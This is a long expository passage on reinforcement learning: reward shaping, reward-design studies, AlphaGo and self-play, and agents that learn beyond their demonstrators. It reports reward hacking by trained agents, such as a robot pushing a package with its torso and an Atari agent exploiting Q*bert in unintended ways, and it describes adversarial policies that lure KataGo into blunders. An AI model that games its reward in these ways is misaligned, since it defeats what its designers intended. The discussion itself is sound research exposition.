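Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with some set of Q-values and receives the shaping rewards. The other starts with the same Q-values, but with each state's potential added to all the Q-values in that state, and receives no shaping rewards. Wiewiora shows that if both agents go through the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amount at every update.

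Their estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. So if both agents choose actions based only on the differences between Q-values, they will choose each action with the same probability. Wiewiora notes that almost all policies used in reinforcement learning choose this way. Examples include always taking the action with the highest Q-value, doing so with occasional random moves, and the "soft-max" rule, which chooses actions with higher Q-values more often.

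The designer's potential acts as a first guess about the value of each place. In the maze, the shaped agent therefore behaves like an unshaped one that starts with a value of 0.59 for either step from the start and zero for everything on the shortcut. After one visit to the shortcut, the agent lowers the value of the step toward it to zero and keeps 0.59 for the step along the known route.

An agent can correct a poor starting guess and still learn the best policy, but the guess can greatly affect how long this takes. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. When the initial values are below the true ones, the time the agent needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, the time grows only polynomially. Wiewiora warns designers to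 consider this when choosing potentials.

Optimism also helps the agent find the shortcut. Suppose the designer gives the two squares that nobody has explored a potential of 1 instead of 0. The table shows the resulting reward for each step of the shortcut.

| Potential of the shortcut's two squares | First step | Second step | Third step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.59 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
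| 1 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.22 |

The total is the same, but the agent now gets a positive reward as soon as it enters. Its estimate for the first step is 0.31 after one visit and settles at 0.22, so it never goes back to the known route. Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, rely on similar optimism.

Drawing the agent toward unexplored states takes extra practice, since the agent will also enter every unexplored dead end. Someone must also decide which states count as unexplored, which is easy on a grid but much harder for a robot or a language model. A potential that requires less knowledge of the task can be a good compromise. Ng, Harada and Russell tested one on a grid where moves succeeded about 80% of the time. They estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which requires knowing only the goal's position. This estimate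 also applies to squares the designer has never considered, though it discourages routes that begin by leading away from the goal.

Wiewiora's proof applies to agents that keep a separate estimate for every state and action, and he extends it to several related learning methods. He leaves open whether shaping rewards could do something that starting values can't when states vary continuously.

### How shaping saves experience

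Plain rewards avoid the damage a designer's guess can do, but they leave the agent to rely on exploration alone. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) point out that even the best general-purpose exploration has to visit every state at least once in the worst case. Most interesting tasks have far too many states for that. They set out to prove how much experience a designer's knowledge can save.

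The method modifies UCBVI, an existing algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more, so the agent keeps trying an action until it has good evidence that the action is poor. In the modified version, the designer supplies a rough value Ṽ(s) for every state. The algorithm scales the bonuses by Ṽ, so the agent explores less where Ṽ is low. It also caps the estimated value of each state at β times Ṽ(s), where β is a number of at least 1 that allows for the designer's errors.

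The cap lets the agent skip parts of the environment. If even the capped value of a region is lower than what the agent can earn elsewhere, the agent soon stops going there and never has to explore anything it could reach only through that region. In the paper's example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the exit lies to the right. An agent without guidance explores both halves, while a good Ṽ rules out the left half, which halves the number of states to search.

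The main result concerns regret, the total reward the agent misses during training compared with always following the best policy. One part of the regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs. The other part grows with the square root of that number, as in the original algorithm, but depends only on the states that the designer's values do not rule out. When those values rule out most of the environment, regret can be far lower than with the original algorithm.

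The guarantee requires the true value of every state to be no more than β times the designer's guess. In the six-step maze, a guess of zero for the shortcut breaks this condition, because any multiple of zero is still zero. The cap would then hold the shortcut's estimated value at zero however often the agent walked through it. Experience eventually corrects a bad guess under potential-based shaping, but it can't correct a guess that is far too low here, because the cap saves the agent effort by limiting how high its estimates can go.

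A larger β gives some protection, and Gupta and colleagues show that an agent can work out a suitable β during training. But β has to be large enough to correct the designer's worst underestimate. If the designer had given the shortcut's squares 0.1, β would have to be 10. The cap at the start would then be 5.9, which is far above any return the maze can offer, so it would rule out nothing. Shaping therefore helps most when the designer is roughly right everywhere. If the designer is right about almost everything but badly underestimates one promising region, a β large enough to keep that region in the search gives up much of shaping's benefit, while a smaller β makes the agent miss the region.

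### What people write in practice

Gupta and colleagues remark that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. Instead, practitioners mostly write whatever extra rewards seem sensible and adjust them until the agent performs well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises that a reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth and colleagues observe that the book departs from this advice when it adds a bonus to encourage exploration.

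The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true measure of success is 1 for each step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

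Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure. They then changed one setting of the learning method and ranked the rewards again. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, which suggests that the quality of a reward depends on the learning method as well as the task. Three of the four comparisons changed the discount factor, which changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so low agreement there is less surprising. But the fourth changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each experience moves the estimates, and agreement was still only 0.11.

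They also tried 107 rewards with four different learning algorithms. One reward led to a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. For two of the algorithms, the best reward tested was the true measure itself, with no shaping. So a reward tuned by trial and error may reflect the particular learning algorithm as much as the task.

Then they asked 30 people to train the best agent they could in an hour. Most were doctoral students, and all of them had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. The results were poor for such a simple task.

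- When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that matched the intended one. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did.
- Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

The usual mistake, also made with the bicycle twenty-five years earlier, was to rate each situation by how good it seemed without considering how the ratings would add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though each number looks reasonable alone.

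The study covers only one artificial task, and an hour is a short time. It also shows a different failure from the one in the maze. The participants understood the task and had no hidden shortcut to overlook, but they failed to express what they knew. A shaping reward can therefore limit an agent to even less than its designer understands.

### Dense and sparse rewards in 2026

A reward is sparse if the agent receives it only on success, and dense if the agent also receives it along the way. Three papers from 2026 compare the two on harder tasks, and the results depend heavily on how often the agent succeeds before training starts.

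In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on twelve tabletop tasks such as picking up objects and inserting plugs. The robots succeeded in 17% of attempts with a sparse reward and 74% with the dense rewards that people had written for the benchmark. A robot arm that starts with random movements almost never inserts a plug by accident, so the sparse reward gives it practically nothing to learn from.

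Language models that use tools show a much smaller gap. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models of three sizes to plan trips. A model had to search for flights, hotels and so on, then write an itinerary that met every requirement, such as staying within the budget. The sparse reward gave credit only for a perfect plan. The dense reward also gave credit for each requirement met, and the semi-sparse reward for meeting all the requirements of one kind. The staged reward began dense and became sparse during training. The table gives the percentage of perfect plans on 1,000 test requests. Its last column gives the largest model's average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions unrelated to travel.

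| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward alone is not good enough, because it never came first. But it was never more than 3.3 points behind, and on 1,000 requests a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. Sparse rewards did so well partly because the models had already learned from 1,198 successful examples by a stronger model. Before that, they produced a perfect plan at most once in a thousand attempts, so a sparse reward would have taught them very little. The examples gave the models some of the guidance that the designer would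 otherwise have had to build into the reward.

The choice of practice tasks can have a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues trained the middle-sized model only on hard requests, it produced perfect plans 25.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% when they trained it on a mix of easy and hard ones. The easy requests gave the model early successes to learn from, without changing what counted as success.

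The last column of the table shows that the largest model scored 5.2 points lower on the factual questions after training with the dense reward than before. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a reward so detailed that the model became too specialised in travel plans. Density can't be the whole explanation, because the model's score also fell by 3.2 points with the sparse reward, but rose by a point with the semi-sparse one. The smallest model improved on these questions under every reward. The experiments only included models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

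In this task, the dense reward doesn't favour a worse plan over a perfect one, since a perfect plan also earns all the partial credits. Rewards for robot tasks lack this guarantee. Lee and colleagues used a language model to write reward programs for their robots, then had it watch videos of the trained robots and revise the programs. In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package to a target with its hands. With an early reward, the robot always succeeded, but it leaned on the package with its torso. The system then revised the program to reward moving the package only if both hands were touching it.

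The correction was reasonable because the instruction called for pushing the package, and another automatic method had produced robots that threw it. Designers usually try to prevent reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way they did not intend. But if the user had only wanted the package delivered, the same correction would have removed a method that worked. A record of rewards and successes can't show whether a correction prevented reward hacking or removed a useful method, because that depends on what the user cares about.

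Lee and colleagues also found a case where shaping blocked discovery. In a basketball task, the robot had to catch the ball and throw it into the basket. The rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from experimenting with throws. The designer was right that the robot needs the ball first, but rewarding the catch gave the robot a reason to keep the ball instead of throwing it.

A dense reward can be learned from the agent's own runs, without the designer's ideas about intermediate steps. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) do this in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* by training a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones. The agent gets extra reward for situations and actions that occurred more often in successful runs, and loses reward for those that occurred more often in failed runs. The classifier keeps learning from new runs,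 so the extra reward changes with the agent's experience.

The researchers tested this method in four simulated tasks on π0, a large pretrained model for controlling robots that initially succeeded 10 to 30% of the time. With the extra reward, π0 reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with the sparse reward alone. On a real robot arm, the method passed 80% success on all three tasks, including two on which the sparse reward had produced no improvement. These robots also started from policies trained on human demonstrations, so people had already supplied the first successes.

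Tsao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, any policy that is best under their combined reward also succeeds as often as possible. This guarantee is narrower than the one from Ng, Harada and Russell because it covers success but not speed. In the six-step maze, both routes count as fully successful because both reach the exit. In the proof's version of the reward, an action the agent has never tried receives the largest possible penalty. An agent whose past successes all came from the known route would therefore earn more by repeating it, and the reward could begin to favour the shortcut only after the agent had found it by chance. The classifier used in practice is less strict, since it can score an untried action by its resemblance to familiar ones. But a reward learned from past successes still favours whatever succeeded first, which for a robot that began by copying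 people is usually the human way of doing the task.

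## What happened when game-playing programs learned without human games?

When a robot starts by copying people, its later success doesn't show how well it would have done without copying. Games allow something closer to a controlled comparison, because researchers can train one program on records of human games and another without them, then have the two play each other.

The best-known comparison comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are short, but people have spent thousands of years working out how to play well.

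### How AlphaGo used human games

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by imitating people. DeepMind trained a neural network, the policy network, to predict an expert's next move, using 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server (Silver, 2016). The policy network then improved through reinforcement learning. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a position.

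During a match, both networks guided a tree search, which tries out possible continuations before the program commits to a move. At each point, the search looks next at the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the continuations tried so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely tried.

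With this formula, human habits can limit the search. Suppose c is 1. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10 has a bonus of 1 after 100 simulations, while an untried move with a probability of 1 in 1,000 reaches the same bonus only after a million. If the probabilities come from human games, the search may hardly explore moves that people rarely play, however good those moves are.

Starting from human games did not confine AlphaGo to human play. Move 37 of its second game against Lee surprised Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) still gives the move as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

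### Self-play with search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training loop with five steps.

1. A single network starts with random weights. For any position, it gives a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the current player's chances.
2. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of tree search guided by the network. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
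3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The result z is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. At regular intervals, the updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of practice games.

Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, step 4 reduces this error:

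(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. The network learns to propose immediately the moves that the search took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from those better proposals. To keep the program from settling on certain moves too early, the developers added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried.

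Turing's point that rewards convey little information applies here too. The first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. A win or a loss is one bit, so all the results come to about 0.6 megabytes. The search provided far more detailed guidance by assigning a probability to every move in every position. It calculated these probabilities from the rules and the network's own estimates, without any human opinion about good play.

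### How much difference did the human games make?

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result as a sign that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

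The score alone is poor evidence that giving up human games made AlphaGo Zero stronger, because it also had a better network. Silver and colleagues measure strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. In a separate test, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. The older program would have gained from both changes while still learning from human games.

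A fairer comparison in the same paper uses the same network design for both kinds of training. Silver and colleagues trained one copy to predict the moves in KGS games and another by self-play. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately (54.3% against 49.0%). But when the two played each other, both using search, the self-play program was winning within its first 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. The paper plots the final gap but doesn't give a figure for it.

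The paper gives inconsistent results for a related test, predicting the winners of professional games. According to the text, the human-trained network did better, but in the table it has the larger error (0.207 against 0.177). If the table is right, the self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win.

The human-trained network learned only to imitate amateur games. The comparison therefore shows that self-play beats imitation, but not that starting from human games harms a program that then learns by self-play. The best evidence on whether it does is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858.

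Master also used handcrafted features and fast simulated games to judge positions, so we can't assume that the human games explain the whole gap. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, so even if starting from human games weakened it, it still played far above the human level. The results show that human games are unnecessary in Go, but provide much weaker evidence that they are harmful.

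AlphaGo Zero still contained some of its designers' knowledge. They gave it the exact rules, a scoring method and a network shaped to fit the board's grid. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. This knowledge holds throughout the game, so it couldn't rule out a good move. They left out a rule, used in all earlier programs, against filling in a player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Filling an eye is usually a terrible move, but not always, so the rule could have excluded a good one.

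AlphaZero, the next version, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero even though it did not use the symmetries of Go. It was also strong in chess despite searching far fewer positions than Stockfish, the leading conventional program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million.

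### Old openings and new ideas

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. Three hours into training, it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and controlling territory. It also found several joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that professionals use. At 47 hours it played one of these most often, but it later favoured a previously unknown variation. It learned ladders late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things people learn.

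Human players and the program thus arrived at many of the same ideas independently, which suggests that those ideas reflect Go itself and not just human custom. Similarly, in chess, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that a simple statistical model could detect many human concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The dropped openings are weaker evidence of human error, since a program that plays itself may abandon a sound opening because of how its copies happen to reply.

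Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They treated a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero chose and compared it with inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along an inferior one. Such a v picks out something the chosen plan has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

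Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them.

- They took positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so that the concepts would be ones the program had learned late.
- They taught each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero through example positions, and kept it only if that version's play improved on new examples. The selection of a student that didn't already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates.
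- They then removed another 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for the concept as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

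| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king enough for White to give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

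The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 for results this spread out. The gain is therefore less certain than reported, though probably still not due to chance. A larger problem is that no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions, so the grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, adds that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

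The puzzles would be good evidence of discovery even if the teaching had failed completely. Some of the world's best players missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves at first, then described some of the ideas as new and "not natural". AlphaZero's reward had reinforced those ideas because they won games, whether or not an expert would have approved of them.

### StarCraft and Dota

Human games mattered much more in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. A player can't see the whole map and faces about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. DeepMind's program AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, and it relied on human games throughout its training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. An agent that has learned to fight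 with ground units will usually do worse when it first builds aircraft, and trying things at random will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well. The panel that needed three pushes posed the same problem on a far smaller scale.

To measure what human data contributed, they added its uses one at a time. On the scale in this table, a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's built-in "very easy" bot scores 418 and its "elite" bot scores 603.

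| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| As above, with a penalty for departing from the imitating policy | 1,400 |
| As above, with rewards for following strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was much worse than the very easy bot. The penalty for departing from human play added 380 points, because it kept the agent practising a wide range of human strategies that it would otherwise have dropped. With enough training, the penalty might have become a limit of the objective. These tests used a single map and match-up and much less training than the full system, so they show only that learning from scratch failed badly within that budget.

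OpenAI took a different approach with Dota 2, a game between two teams of five "heroes" that lasts about 45 minutes. Its program, OpenAI Five, learned by self-play and made almost no use of human games. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. But its reward contained plenty of human knowledge. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists about twenty things that earned or lost points, including gold, damage to enemy buildings and time spent in the wrong part of the map. Winning was worth 5 points and each unit of gold 0.006, so before various adjustments, a hero earned as many points from about 830 gold as from the win. The developers modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply.

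The developers also tried a smaller run in which the reward depended only on winning or losing. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where random play is rated 0 and the version that beat the champions is rated 254. It consistently beat a hand-written program rated about 100, which surprised the developers, but it needed far more practice than an agent with the shaped reward. It was also weaker early in the game than in the fights near the end. The run doesn't show which reward would eventually lead to better play, and the reward wasn't the only difference, because the developers also made this agent look further ahead.

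The designers of OpenAI Five also scripted some decisions, such as which items to buy. Berner and colleagues expected that the agent could ultimately play better if it made these decisions itself. But when they gave it control of new actions, it sometimes quickly learned never to use them, so it didn't explore enough to find the situations in which they helped.

### When the other players are people

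More practice may eventually make up for missing human games in StarCraft, but perhaps not in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Nobody can get far in it without cooperating with others and sometimes betraying them. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which the players can't talk and must show their intentions through their moves. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that trained on more than 150,000 human games and then by self-play, and beat the popular rule-based programs.

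*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned without human games or reward shaping. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. An agent trained on human games lost badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human games.

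DORA had learned a way of playing that works when everyone else plays the same way. Other ways also work if everyone adopts them, just as traffic can keep to the left or the right. This doesn't matter in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a perfect strategy won't lose on average to any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that in games with cooperation, self-play alone may fail with human partners even with infinite computing power. For example, two agents that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

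This limit comes from the objective, because the agent trains to do well against copies of itself, while its designer wants it to do well among people. Human games matter more in Diplomacy than in Go, where the best moves don't depend on how people play, because they show how the other players behave, which an agent can't work out from the rules. Having more than two players doesn't cause this difficulty by itself, since self-play has also worked in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

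### Beating a superhuman Go program

A perfect strategy for Go would be safe against every opponent, but a program trained by self-play only approximates it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained agents solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The agents did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders.

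The same attack, without further training, worked on other superhuman Go programs. Human experts also learned to use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo further against the attack did not remove the core weakness. Go programs can therefore be far stronger than people in ordinary games and still misjudge positions that a person can learn to set up.

A likely explanation is that self-play gives a program practice only in the positions that its own copies reach. The copies don't learn to answer a strange plan if none of them tries it. AlphaStar's developers had tried to prevent this by training additional agents solely to find weaknesses in the main agents and in the whole group. In their tests, adding these agents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. This helps with the weaknesses the extra agents find, but they may not find all of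 them.

The attack is evidence against the idea that AlphaZero's successors simply know how Go works, but it doesn't support the claim that they know only what their designers knew. No designer taught KataGo the blunder. Wang and colleagues trained agents to win against it, and those agents discovered a weakness that KataGo's makers had missed.

### Which features of Go mattered

Go's exact rules let the program practise in the real game rather than a model of it, and they made tree search possible during training. An agent that practises in a simulator of robots or materials has no guarantee that the simulator matches the real system.

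Go also has an unambiguous winner, so human judgement does not limit the training signal. DeepMind's researchers could find out whether move 37 worked by finishing the game, even if they did not understand the move. In many other fields, the result arrives years later or depends on someone's opinion. A designer who replaces that result with an expert's guess brings back the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton warn about.

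Self-play also gives a program a well-matched opponent. When two programs play Go at random, one of them still wins, so a win-or-lose reward provides information from the first game. As the program improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games difficult without anyone designing harder exercises. Robots learning to insert plugs get almost no early information from a sparse reward. Mathematics has exact rules and proof checkers, but no opponent that automatically sets problems of the right difficulty.

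AlphaStar's results show that these advantages may not be enough. StarCraft has fixed rules, a clear winner and opponents of equal strength, yet the agent trained without human data barely learned to play. In Go, a program has at most a few hundred moves to consider and can search ahead from any position. StarCraft offers far more choices, hides part of the map and requires long plans that yield nothing until they are nearly complete.

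AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that a program can't surpass what its designers know about a task, but it doesn't show that designers in other fields should discard human examples. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master started from human play and still surpassed it, because their later training rewarded winning rather than imitating people. For fields without Go's advantages, there is more evidence for starting with human examples and then rewarding results than for starting from nothing.

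## Can a learner outdo the people whose examples or judgements train it?

Writing a summary or giving advice doesn't produce a winner the way a game of Go does, so the training signal for such tasks usually has to come from people. They can show the agent what to do or judge what it has done. Their mistakes enter the signal in both cases, yet agents that learn only from this signal sometimes do better than the people who taught them.

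### Copying people without copying their mistakes

An agent that learns by imitation tries to choose each action as often as the demonstrators do. Suppose three chess players find the best move in some position 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, and each supplies a third of the examples. A perfect imitator finds it 60% of the time, less often than the best player. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that when every expert contributes equally in every situation, an exact copy of their combined behaviour can't earn more reward on average than the best of them.

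The imitator can do better if it stops matching frequencies and always takes the commonest move, which amounts to a majority vote. If three independent experts are each right 60% of the time, at least two of them are right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With 101 such experts, the majority is right about 98% of the time. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. If four players in ten find the best move and the other six make six different blunders, the best move still gets the most votes.

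Voting helps only if the experts make different mistakes. If the three experts always agree, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each expert alone. If most of them make the same mistake, the majority is wrong too. In the maze with the swinging panel, an agent that followed the majority vote of a hundred demonstrators would avoid their occasional wrong turns, but it would never push the panel if none of them had.

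A language model's temperature setting moves it between these two ways of acting. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it has learned. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players rated below a chosen limit. The training text included the moves and results, but not the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its players.

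The gain came mainly from a few positions in each game. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chess program Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same relation doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 data were less varied. But with only three models, the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from the effects of everything else that changes with the players' strength.

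The two successful models outplayed everyone in their training data, so imitation can produce a model better than its best demonstrator. This doesn't show that the models discovered anything about chess. Zhang and colleagues report evidence only that errors were removed, not that the models found solutions a human expert could not have devised. They also prove that voting can combine the knowledge of experts who each know a different part of a task and act at random elsewhere. An agent that learned from them would know more than any one expert, but no more than all of them together.

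### Going beyond the best example

Plain imitation ignores what the demonstrators were trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from their behaviour, then trains an agent on that reward. In principle, the agent could pursue the same aim more skilfully than they did. But the usual methods infer a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so the demonstrators' skill still limits the agent.

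*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by using a ranking of the demonstrations. Its method, T-REX, trains a neural network to assign rewards to states so that the higher-ranked of two demonstrations gets the higher total. In the maze, someone who had never found the panel might demonstrate routes of 20, 17 and 14 moves and rank the shortest first. A reward that subtracts a little for every move fits this ranking and also favours the eight-move route, which nobody demonstrated.

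Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they used twelve demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked by true game score. They hid the score display so that the network couldn't read it. The table compares the best demonstration with the new agent's average score in the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
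| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The agent beat its best example in seven games. A complete ranking of twelve runs contains only about 29 bits, hardly more than one demonstration of the fourteen-move route through the maze. But the agent can learn from the ranking what counts as an improvement, and then improve further through its own practice.

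The network sometimes learned the wrong reward from the ranking. In Pong, its reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, its reward matched the true score poorly, yet the agent found it could score repeatedly by getting an enemy to jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. It's hard to credit that discovery to a correct inference about the demonstrator's aim.

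Results were weaker when the rankings or demonstrations came from people. Paid workers who compared videos of the runs agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Agents trained on their choices beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. When human novices gave the demonstrations, which were ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

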